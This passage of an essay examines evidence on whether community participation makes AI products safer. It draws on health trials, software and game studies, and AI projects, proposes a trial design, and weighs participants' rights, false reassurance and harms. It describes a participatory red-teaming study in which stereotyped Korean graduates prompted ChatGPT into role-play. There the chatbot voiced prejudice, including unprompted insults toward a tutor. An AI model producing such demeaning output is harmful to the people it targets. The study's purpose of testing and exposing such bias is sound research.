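Several other trials in Wiles and colleagues' review are closer to what a company might do, and their results are mixed. Patients helped to write a leaflet about controlling one's own pain relief after surgery. Readers found it clearer and learned more from it, but they worried just as much. A course on patient safety that patients had helped to develop and teach did not change junior doctors' attitudes to safety. American Indian community members helped to develop a programme for giving up smoking. More of its participants said they had quit, but saliva tests showed no difference. A company that asks users whether its product has helped them could be misled in the same way.

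Wiles and colleagues judged the overall risk of bias in the trials to be high. Most trials collected no data on whether participation did any harm.

A trial in Ghana tested a form of participation closer to oversight. In *Effect of Community Engagement Interventions on Patient Safety and Risk Reduction Efforts* (2015), Alhassan, Nketiah-Amponsah and colleagues randomly chose 32 of 64 clinics for assessment by local people. Church groups, traders, youth clubs and others rated their nearest clinic on matters such as waiting times, staff attitudes and drug supply. Clinic heads then discussed the ratings with patients and the national insurance authority, which accredits the clinics, and agreed on improvements with deadlines. Facilitators checked on progress three months later, and the best clinic in a district could win a plaque and about $280.

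Clinics that local people had assessed improved more than the other clinics, by about 10 points out of 100 on leadership and accountability and by 7 points on staff competence. The scores measure staff efforts to make care safer, such as having the right procedures in place, not how many patients were harmed. The trial also can't separate the effect of the local groups from the effects of the prize and the accrediting authority's presence. Still, participants did more than offer advice, because somebody came back to check whether the clinic had acted.

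There is much less evidence on partnerships between patients and professionals. In a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Lowe, Ryan and colleagues (2021) looked for trials in which patients and professionals met regularly, contributed as equals and made actual decisions about health services. Most of the mothers' groups would probably not qualify, because they were not joint meetings with health staff. The reviewers found only five trials up to April 2019. Two of these compared a partnership with usual practice, but neither produced usable results on the outcomes the reviewers were assessing. The reviewers had very low confidence in the findings and called the effects of partnership uncertain.

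Advisory councils most closely resemble the chatbot company's panel. In *The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes*, Sharma, Knox and colleagues (2017) found 32 papers on patients in such roles. Half were case studies, and none was a prospective experiment on patient safety; the Ghanaian trial came out shortly after their search ended. One hospital reported 62% fewer medical errors after patients had advised on its redesign, but a redesigned hospital also differs from the old one in many ways unrelated to their advice.

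In Colorado, a council of farmers, ranchers, teachers and students helped turn medical guidelines into messages for their neighbours, and blood pressure control improved. The researchers compared people who had encountered the campaign with people who had not, but they did not test the same campaign without the council's help, so the improvement may show only that a campaign is better than none. Sharma and colleagues also think successful projects are more likely to be published.

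Medical trials should be a good source of evidence about the effects of participation, because researchers now often involve patients in planning them and routinely record adverse events, the harms patients suffer during a trial. *Patient and public involvement and engagement (PPIE) in Otolaryngology research* (Lodhi, Kong and colleagues, 2025) examined 346 articles on ear, nose and throat treatments. Only ten described any patient involvement, and none of those reported whether it had affected adverse events. Involvement was probably more common than the articles show, since a 2019 survey cited in the paper found that 91.5% of active surgical trials in Britain had involved patients. Researchers seem to be involving patients without recording the effects.

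### Software and health games

Research on ordinary software goes back decades but relies mainly on correlations between how much users took part and how well a project turned out. Jun He and William King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined 82 studies and judged participation to be "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". Participation affected people's attitudes and behaviour towards a system more than it affected productivity.

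Abelein, Sharp and Paech (2013), in *Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?*, are more enthusiastic. They collected 133 correlations between user involvement and success from 86 studies, and 92% were positive. But they counted only statistically significant correlations, which excluded studies that found no clear link. The share of projects that benefited could therefore be much lower than 92%.

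The studies' definition of success is also a poor guide to safety. Fifty of them measured whether users were satisfied, 18 how much they used the system, and 17 its quality. Harm was not one of the categories. Users can be strongly attached to a product that may be unsafe for some of them, as with GPT-4o.

Health games provide a more objective test, because researchers have measured whether players change their behaviour. In *Is Participatory Design Associated with the Effectiveness of Serious Digital Games*, DeSmet, Thompson and colleagues (2016) analysed 58 games that encourage habits such as exercise or a better diet. Games designed with users, which the researchers had expected to work best, changed behaviour very little, by an average of 0.075 standard deviations, compared with 0.520 for games that users had only tested. The 0.520 figure is imprecise, with a range of 0.150 to 0.890,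 but the difference between the two was statistically significant.

Results seemed to depend on which part of a game users had helped design. Games did better when users had worked on the challenge, and worse when they had worked on the characters or the game world. This fits the suspicion that letting teenagers choose a chatbot's avatar does little for its safety, though the games were judged on healthy habits, not harm. The trials randomly assigned players to games but not developers to design methods, so developers who chose participation may have been attempting harder problems or had less money for everything else.

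### AI systems

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an early and unusually thorough project that let people build an AI system's decision rule. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers, who might each handle over 100 donations on a busy day, often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer but could mean longer drives for the volunteers who deliver it.

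The researchers recruited 23 donors, volunteers, employees and staff of recipient organisations, 15 of whom completed all the individual sessions. Participants repeatedly chose which of two organisations should receive a donation, given facts such as the distance, the local poverty rate and the date of the last delivery. A program used these choices to model each person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and then picked whichever they thought represented them better, the model or the rules.

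For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda rule. With *m* recipients, the one in position *k* of a ranking gets *m* − *k* points. Suppose a volunteer's model ranks a pantry first, a shelter second and a youth club third, while an employee's ranks the shelter first, the club second and the pantry third. The pantry gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, the shelter 1 + 2 = 3 and the club 0 + 1 = 1, so the dispatcher sees the shelter at the top of the recommendations.

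When the researchers tested the finished rule on past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the staff made decisions. The fairer distribution is a measured benefit from a process that gave participants real influence. But the test compared the algorithm only with human dispatchers. It did not include an algorithm built without participation, and an engineer who had told a program to favour poorer neighbourhoods might have done as well. The people who ate the food did not take part. The researchers relied on recipient organisations' staff to represent them, partly because these clients generally did not know how the donations reached them.

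The public constitution experiment described earlier came closer to the right comparison by testing a model trained on the public's principles against one trained on Anthropic's own. But it used only one constitution of each kind, so the public model's lower bias might reflect the wording of a few principles more than the fact that the public wrote them. The experiment also tested the models' answers but did not measure effects on users.

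No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared harm to users from AI products built with and without community participation. One reason may be that there is little to compare. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) reports that most participatory efforts in AI are limited in scope, and *Who Is in the Room?* (2026) calls the use of participatory design for AI in health care "remarkably limited". *The Right to AI* (2025) describes an open dispute over whether participation changes AI design at all or is mostly symbolic.

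Even projects that take participation seriously tend to evaluate the process. *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research* (Thompson, Bartle and colleagues, 2025) describes a British project that uses AI to study people with several long-term illnesses. The project began with 30 public contributors from across the country and brought contributors into technical meetings that usually exclude them. The team assessed their involvement through surveys, feedback forms and a log of its effects on the research. Contributors wanted the AI to predict quality of life, periods of wellness and independence, but the health records contained none of these, so the researchers worked with what the records did contain, such as hospital admissions and deaths. A study of whether participation improves a product could easily miss the improvements that participants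 cared about because nobody had collected the data.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Participation can mean an hour of testing or a veto, so the average effect across all its forms is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. If a review combined ten projects in which panels prevented serious harm with ninety in which people chose colours, participation might appear barely effective.

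Careful companies may also be more likely to invite participation. In a hypothetical group of 50 careful and 50 careless companies with one product each, 40 of the careful companies and 10 of the careless ones use participation. Serious faults occur in 10% of the careful companies' products and 40% of the careless companies' products, with or without participation. Among the 50 products made with participation, 4 + 4 = 8 have serious faults, or 16%. Among the other 50, 1 + 16 = 17 do, or 34%. The products made with participation have about half the rate of serious faults, even though participation has no effect in this example.

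Random assignment would remove this bias, but rare harms would be just as hard to count. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000 and participation halved that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. DeSmet and colleagues mention that researchers also may not know what a comparison group should hold constant until participants have started to contribute.

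Good trials are scarce, and the Cochrane review found a lack of evidence that participation works, not evidence that it does not. Its few trials were small and could have missed a large benefit or a large harm. The trials that Wiles and colleagues pooled are similarly inconclusive about mothers' deaths. The odds ratio was 1.10, with a range of 0.81 to 1.51, so the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about a fifth to an increase of about a half.

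Showing that participation has little or no effect requires a narrow range of estimates close to zero. Wiles and colleagues cite another review that found such a range for one modest use of participation, in which members of the public helped write the leaflets that invite people to join a trial. Recruitment rose by one percentage point, with a range from a one-point fall to a three-point rise, so a large benefit is unlikely. Nobody has estimated a range for the effect of community participation on the safety of AI products.

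### A trial that could settle it

A foundation or a government could pay for a trial by funding many small teams to build the same product, such as a companion chatbot for autistic teenagers. Every team would start from the same language model and have the same deadline and budget. The organisers would then assign the teams at random to three groups:

- One group would spend a fixed part of its budget on a panel of autistic teenagers, with access to the prototype for several months and a written answer to every objection.
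- Another would spend the same amount on clinicians and professional red-teamers.
- The third would spend it on development in whatever way it liked, except on those two.

The equal budgets would avoid the flaw in the Colorado studies, where one side had a campaign and the other had nothing. The second group matters because a company that drops its panel could spend the money on other safety work, and it needs to know whether the panel or that work does more good.

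Evaluators would test every chatbot with the same long simulated conversations, without knowing which group it came from. Autistic people who had not advised any team would help write these tests and choose the outcomes to measure before development began. If the panel members wrote the tests, their own teams would have an unfair advantage.

The trial would need a lot of teams, because thousands of conversations with one chatbot still reveal only how one team performed. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, the number of teams in each should be about:

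15.7 × (standard deviation between teams ÷ difference to detect)²

Suppose chatbots built without a panel respond dangerously in 20% of the test conversations on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between teams. To detect a fall to 12%, a difference of 8 points, the trial would need 15.7 × (10 ÷ 8)², or about 25 teams in each group and 75 in all. AI agents now write much of the code, which makes building that many chatbots for an experiment far more practical than it once was, and recruiting enough panels might be harder.

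Simulated conversations cannot show whether real teenagers become dependent on chatbots. In a second stage, researchers could randomly assign consenting teenagers to chatbots that had passed a minimum safety test, and compare their loneliness, sleep and time spent with friends over at least six months. An independent committee would be able to stop the study. The study would still be too small to measure the rarest harms.

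Companies with products already on sale could learn about those harms from what Sharma and colleagues call a stepped-wedge design. A firm with 30 apps might introduce a community panel to all of them over three years, in random order. Comparing incident reports from apps that already had a panel with reports from apps still without one would show whether serious harm fell once the panels started work. The firm would have to count incidents the same way throughout, since a good panel might at first encourage more people to report them.

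## The right to a say, and the harms of relying on participation

Such a trial might find that panels of autistic teenagers make chatbots no safer. The company could still owe those teenagers a say in a product built for them, much as a town owes its residents a vote even if experts would choose a better mayor. The arguments for this view come mainly from democratic theory.

### Who is owed a say

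Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law. The political scientist Robert Dahl applied it to governments in 1970, and many theorists now extend it to companies. A rival principle gives a say only to people who must obey a government's laws. That does little for the chatbot's users, because the company can't pass laws. Yet the company can change the chatbot's character overnight, even when a lonely teenager relies on it as their main confidant. *The Right to AI* appeals to the all-affected principle, arguing that because AI systems influence who gets a loan or a university place, citizens should be able to deliberate on the data these systems use, the goals they pursue and how people can get redress.

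It is hard to decide who counts as affected, which theorists call the boundary problem. People cannot settle it by voting, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote, and a vote on that would raise the same question. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, think this particular regress is harmless. If a departing monarch imposes fair voting rules, the decisions people make under those rules are still democratic. By the same reasoning, a community panel is not a sham merely because the company wrote its rules.

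*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) explains a harder problem, which the philosopher Robert Goodin raised in 2007. Who is affected by a decision can depend on what gets decided. Suppose a company can afford to build either a companion chatbot for autistic teenagers or a reading aid for blind adults. If it builds the chatbot, the blind adults miss out on a reading aid, yet they seem to have no claim to a say because nothing changes for them. Goodin therefore included everyone whom a decision could possibly affect. Since money spent on one thing could nearly always have gone to something else, he concluded that, ideally, almost everyone on earth would have a vote on almost every decision, though he admitted that this was not feasible.

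Lagerspetz objects that people wanted the principle to draw boundaries, and Goodin's version draws none. He also thinks it is a mistake to include people with nothing at stake. Goodin had argued that including them would do no harm, because they would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real people often vote out of prejudice or a mistaken idea of their interests.

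Even random votes would not cancel out exactly. If a million unaffected people each tossed a coin, the margin between the two sides would have a standard deviation of √1,000,000, or 1,000 votes, so a thousand affected people who all voted the same way would lose about 16% of the time. This is a reason to give autistic teenagers their own panel instead of polling the whole public about their chatbot.

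The company can see that its own users fall inside the boundary even if the boundary isn't exact. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the principle, as a warning that something may be wrong when a decision damages people's interests and they have no influence over it. They also mention versions in which influence grows with a person's stake, as when a school's parent–teacher association admits parents but not other neighbours. Under those versions, an autistic user would have a stronger claim than a classmate, who would have a stronger claim than a stranger.

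The principle does not settle what form a say should take. Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* treats it as a principle about who should vote, and leaves the question of which matters should go to a vote to other principles. A say could also mean a right to speak, or a duty on the company to review how its decisions affect people. So the teenagers' claim to be heard does not automatically entitle them to a veto.

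### Legitimacy and respect

Giving people a say can make a decision more legitimate without changing it. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that Google and the European Union have both declared that AI should not reinforce biases. The rule is much the same, but from a democratic point of view it may matter a great deal who adopted it and with what authority. Similarly, the chatbot company and a council of its users might choose the same time limit for conversations, but only the council's choice would be made by people subject to the limit.

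Respect is a more personal reason to give people a say. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, points out that people without a say are likely to be at the mercy of forces they barely control. If the company asks a teenager whether she wants reminders to take a break, and explains its decision when it overrules her, it treats her as someone with her own judgement. It owes her this even if it would have chosen the same reminders without asking her. Lagerspetz restricts his version of the principle to competent adults to avoid disputes about children's rights, but the UN disability convention expressly includes children in its right to participate.

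Neither reason depends on safety. Suppose one company works with autistic teenagers for a year, and a competitor then copies its chatbot exactly. The two chatbots are equally safe, but only the first company has given the teenagers what they were owed. A parent who learns which company consulted them learns something about how that company treats people, but can't infer that its chatbot is safer.

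If every company owes its users a say, the maker of a dangerous chatbot owes it just as much as the maker of a safe one, so meeting this obligation does not show that a company's chatbot is safe. Companies that take the obligation seriously may be more careful in general, but that is weak and indirect evidence of safety.

Being heard also affects how people feel about a decision. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an experiment in which 181 people used a display that showed predicted support for a policy alongside personal experiences that an AI interviewer had collected. The display raised people's trust and their sense that the decision was legitimate, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision Makers* (2013) reports that people who could state an opinion before a decision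 were kinder to the authority afterwards, whatever it decided.

Participants who lose may therefore accept the result of a fair process. But a company could also gain goodwill by consulting people it had no intention of listening to. Neither experiment involved product development, so we don't know how large this effect would be for a chatbot.

### False reassurance

Critics of participation as a safeguard worry that the same goodwill will make people less careful. The human rights lawyer Van Geuns argues in the essay *Beyond the Façade* (2025) that companies use ethics boards and public forums to absorb criticism, turn it into harmless reports, and present the reports as proof that somebody is acting. One practitioner interviewed by Kallina and colleagues described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want" from outsiders. Such answers would reassure customers, but the company would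 learn nothing from them.

Reassurance could do harm even if the participation was sincere and worked. Suppose a panel reduces the share of users whom a chatbot seriously harms from 2% to 1.5%. If 10,000 teenagers would have used the chatbot anyway, the panel spares 50 of them. But if advertising the panel attracts another 5,000 users, the chatbot harms 225 people, compared with 200 if there had been no panel. The new users may also benefit from the chatbot, and some would otherwise have used a worse one, so the advertising is not necessarily harmful overall. But parents who thought the panel had removed the danger might supervise their children less, which could raise the harm rate again.

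Defenders can answer that any safeguard, including a clean test result, may reassure people too much. The remedy is to describe each safeguard accurately. For the chatbot, the company would report the panel's work as information about how it treats people, and publish test results separately as evidence of safety. A regulator should not inspect a company less often merely because it has a panel. These steps would prevent much of the false reassurance, but a journalist or a grateful parent could still write that the chatbot must be safe because autistic people helped make it.

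### Who takes the blame, and what participation replaces

Suppose a 16-year-old girl on the panel approves the chatbot's crisis message, and a user dies after receiving it. The company could say that the community approved the wording. The girl might blame herself, although she never saw the logs and did not know how often the message failed to appear.

Van Geuns calls such arrangements "a buffer against accountability". There are hints of this use in Kallina and colleagues' interviews, though with professional experts rather than community members. One practitioner said the company involved experts "to give us their professional OK" because it did not want to break the law. In the accompanying survey, the people most often responsible for deciding whom to involve and how were developers (44%), senior executives (35%) and in-house lawyers (35%). It would be unfair to blame outsiders for missing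 a danger if insiders chose what to ask them.

It is reasonable to expect members of a well-resourced council with a veto to accept responsibility along with power, at least for whether they judged honestly. But the company still has the engineers, the logs and the revenue, and it makes the final product. It should state in the participants' contracts that it remains responsible for the product's safety, pay their legal costs if anyone sues them, and name an executive who signs off each release. The girl may still feel guilty, but nobody could use her approval as a defence.

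Participation might also replace other protections. A company with $50,000 left before launch could spend it on workshops instead of testing its product in long simulated conversations, and a legislator might decide that an industry with many community panels can regulate itself. This danger is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Van Geuns wants the law to give affected communities the power to halt a system, but his essay describes no case in which voluntary participation prevented a regulation.

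A panel that is free to speak publicly could also call for regulation, as Axon's ethics board, made up mainly of professionals, did over Taser drones.

If a company owes people a say as a right, whether or not it makes the product safer, the cost is part of doing business decently, like wages and wheelchair ramps, and should not come out of the testing budget. A small company may have only one budget. In that case, before it launches, it should pay for tests of the dangers it already knows about, and if it can't also afford to treat participants fairly, it should probably delay the launch.

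### Work and pain without a return

Participants may gain little from a product they improve. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, illustrate this with an invented Vietnamese activist, Thuy, who labels photographs of her country's cultural artefacts so that an image generator will depict them accurately. The company pays her once, then charges her neighbours to use the improved model. Publishers who used to consult Vietnamese people can now generate the pictures themselves. Dalal and colleagues based the story on their experience as AI researchers, but an invented case cannot show how often this happens. They still want communities to take part, with some ownership and control.

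Searching for prejudice can hurt the people who do it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, nine of them still undergraduates. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory term, and employers, tutoring clients and possible marriage partners may look down on people who attended them.

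The researchers advertised on two online forums, one for professionals and one for students, and warned that the material could be offensive. Of the 117 people who responded, the researchers excluded seven whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested the task might be too risky for them, and gave those seven information about counselling. Those selected received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, roughly $15 to $19 an hour.

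After 20 minutes of training, each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express prejudice against people like themselves. Most chose ChatGPT. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in his area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, so he asked ChatGPT to play a parent interviewing a graduate of a *jibangdae* (regional university). In that role, ChatGPT called the tutor shabby and lacking in confidence, which the participant had not suggested. Participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

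Participants completed psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the task. The table gives the size of each change, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The last two sizes are derived from the test statistics that Kim and colleagues report.

| Measure | Change | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
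| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | 0.08 |

The rises in distress and negative emotions are large and unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in esteem for the group was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and would not be after a standard correction for testing six measures. Kim and colleagues say that personal self-esteem remained stable, but a study of 20 people has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the effect size is about 0.66 or larger, so it could easily have missed a moderate fall.

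Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One of them described a pounding heart and had begun to accept the insults instead of contesting them. A participant outside this group said that when the AI spoke, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". A participant who never got the chatbot to say anything discriminatory still felt ashamed of having repeatedly presented himself as inferior to provoke it.

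Most participants nevertheless found the experience positive and wanted to do it again, and 14 thought 45 minutes was too short. They were proud of successful attacks, became more sceptical of AI, and came to see themselves as protecting other people from it. Kim and colleagues describe this as a gain in agency and empowerment. But the evidence for that gain comes from interviews, whereas the negative effects were measured with questionnaires before and after the task. The training had also presented red teaming as a way to make AI safer, which may have encouraged participants to describe themselves as protectors.

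The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of reading insults aimed at one's own group from the effect of reading offensive material in general, or from the strain of a demanding task. It also had no later follow-up, so the distress may have faded within an hour or lasted for weeks. The screening probably made the results milder than they would be at a company that accepted every volunteer. But the researchers had asked applicants about past discomfort with the stereotype, so they may have selected people it bothered more than most.

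### Fair terms

Kim and colleagues took more care than many companies would. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay, and one stopped ten minutes early. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. Afterwards, participants did a breathing exercise, had a debriefing, and had contact details for free counselling for a week. No one reported lasting distress. The study did not test which of these measures helped, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such close attention would be hard to provide on an industrial scale.

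The table adapts these protections to the chatbot company and adds others that deal with the remaining objections.

| Term | What the company would do | What it helps with | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay for all hours, including training and rest, and give participants' organisations free access or a share of later income | Work without a return | Money does not undo distress |
| Support | Screen for risk, keep sessions short, and offer counselling for months afterwards | Pain | Some distress is part of the task |
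| Right to withdraw | Let people stop without losing pay, and delete their contributions where possible | Pressure to continue | The model may already have learned from them |
| Right to publish dissent | Protect private data, but never prevent participants from publishing their objections | False reassurance | Few parents may read them |
| Responsibility | State in writing that the company answers for the product | Shifted blame | Participants may still feel guilty |
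| Separate safety work | Fund tests independently, and let no panel's approval replace them | Displaced testing | Legislators may still regulate less |

Solving the problem in the last row requires help from outside the company. The company can't decide whether a legislature passes a law, however well it treats its panel, and it may lobby against one. Fair treatment could even make false reassurance worse, because well-paid, contented teenagers are better publicity for the company than angry ones.

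The company can reduce the pain by having professional red-teamers carry out most of the attacks, while autistic teenagers suggest situations to test and judge a small number of doubtful replies. This division could work because, in Weidinger and colleagues' experiment, people from a targeted group were no better than outsiders at provoking prejudice once they knew which rule to break. Kim and colleagues also propose counting a chatbot's good answers as successes, so that participants are not rewarded only for finding insults. But many of the Korean participants valued attacking the chatbot and were proud of it, and a company that reserved this work for professionals would take that away from them. Adults who understand the risks should be able to choose it, but the company should start a 14-year-old with suggesting situations and judging replies.
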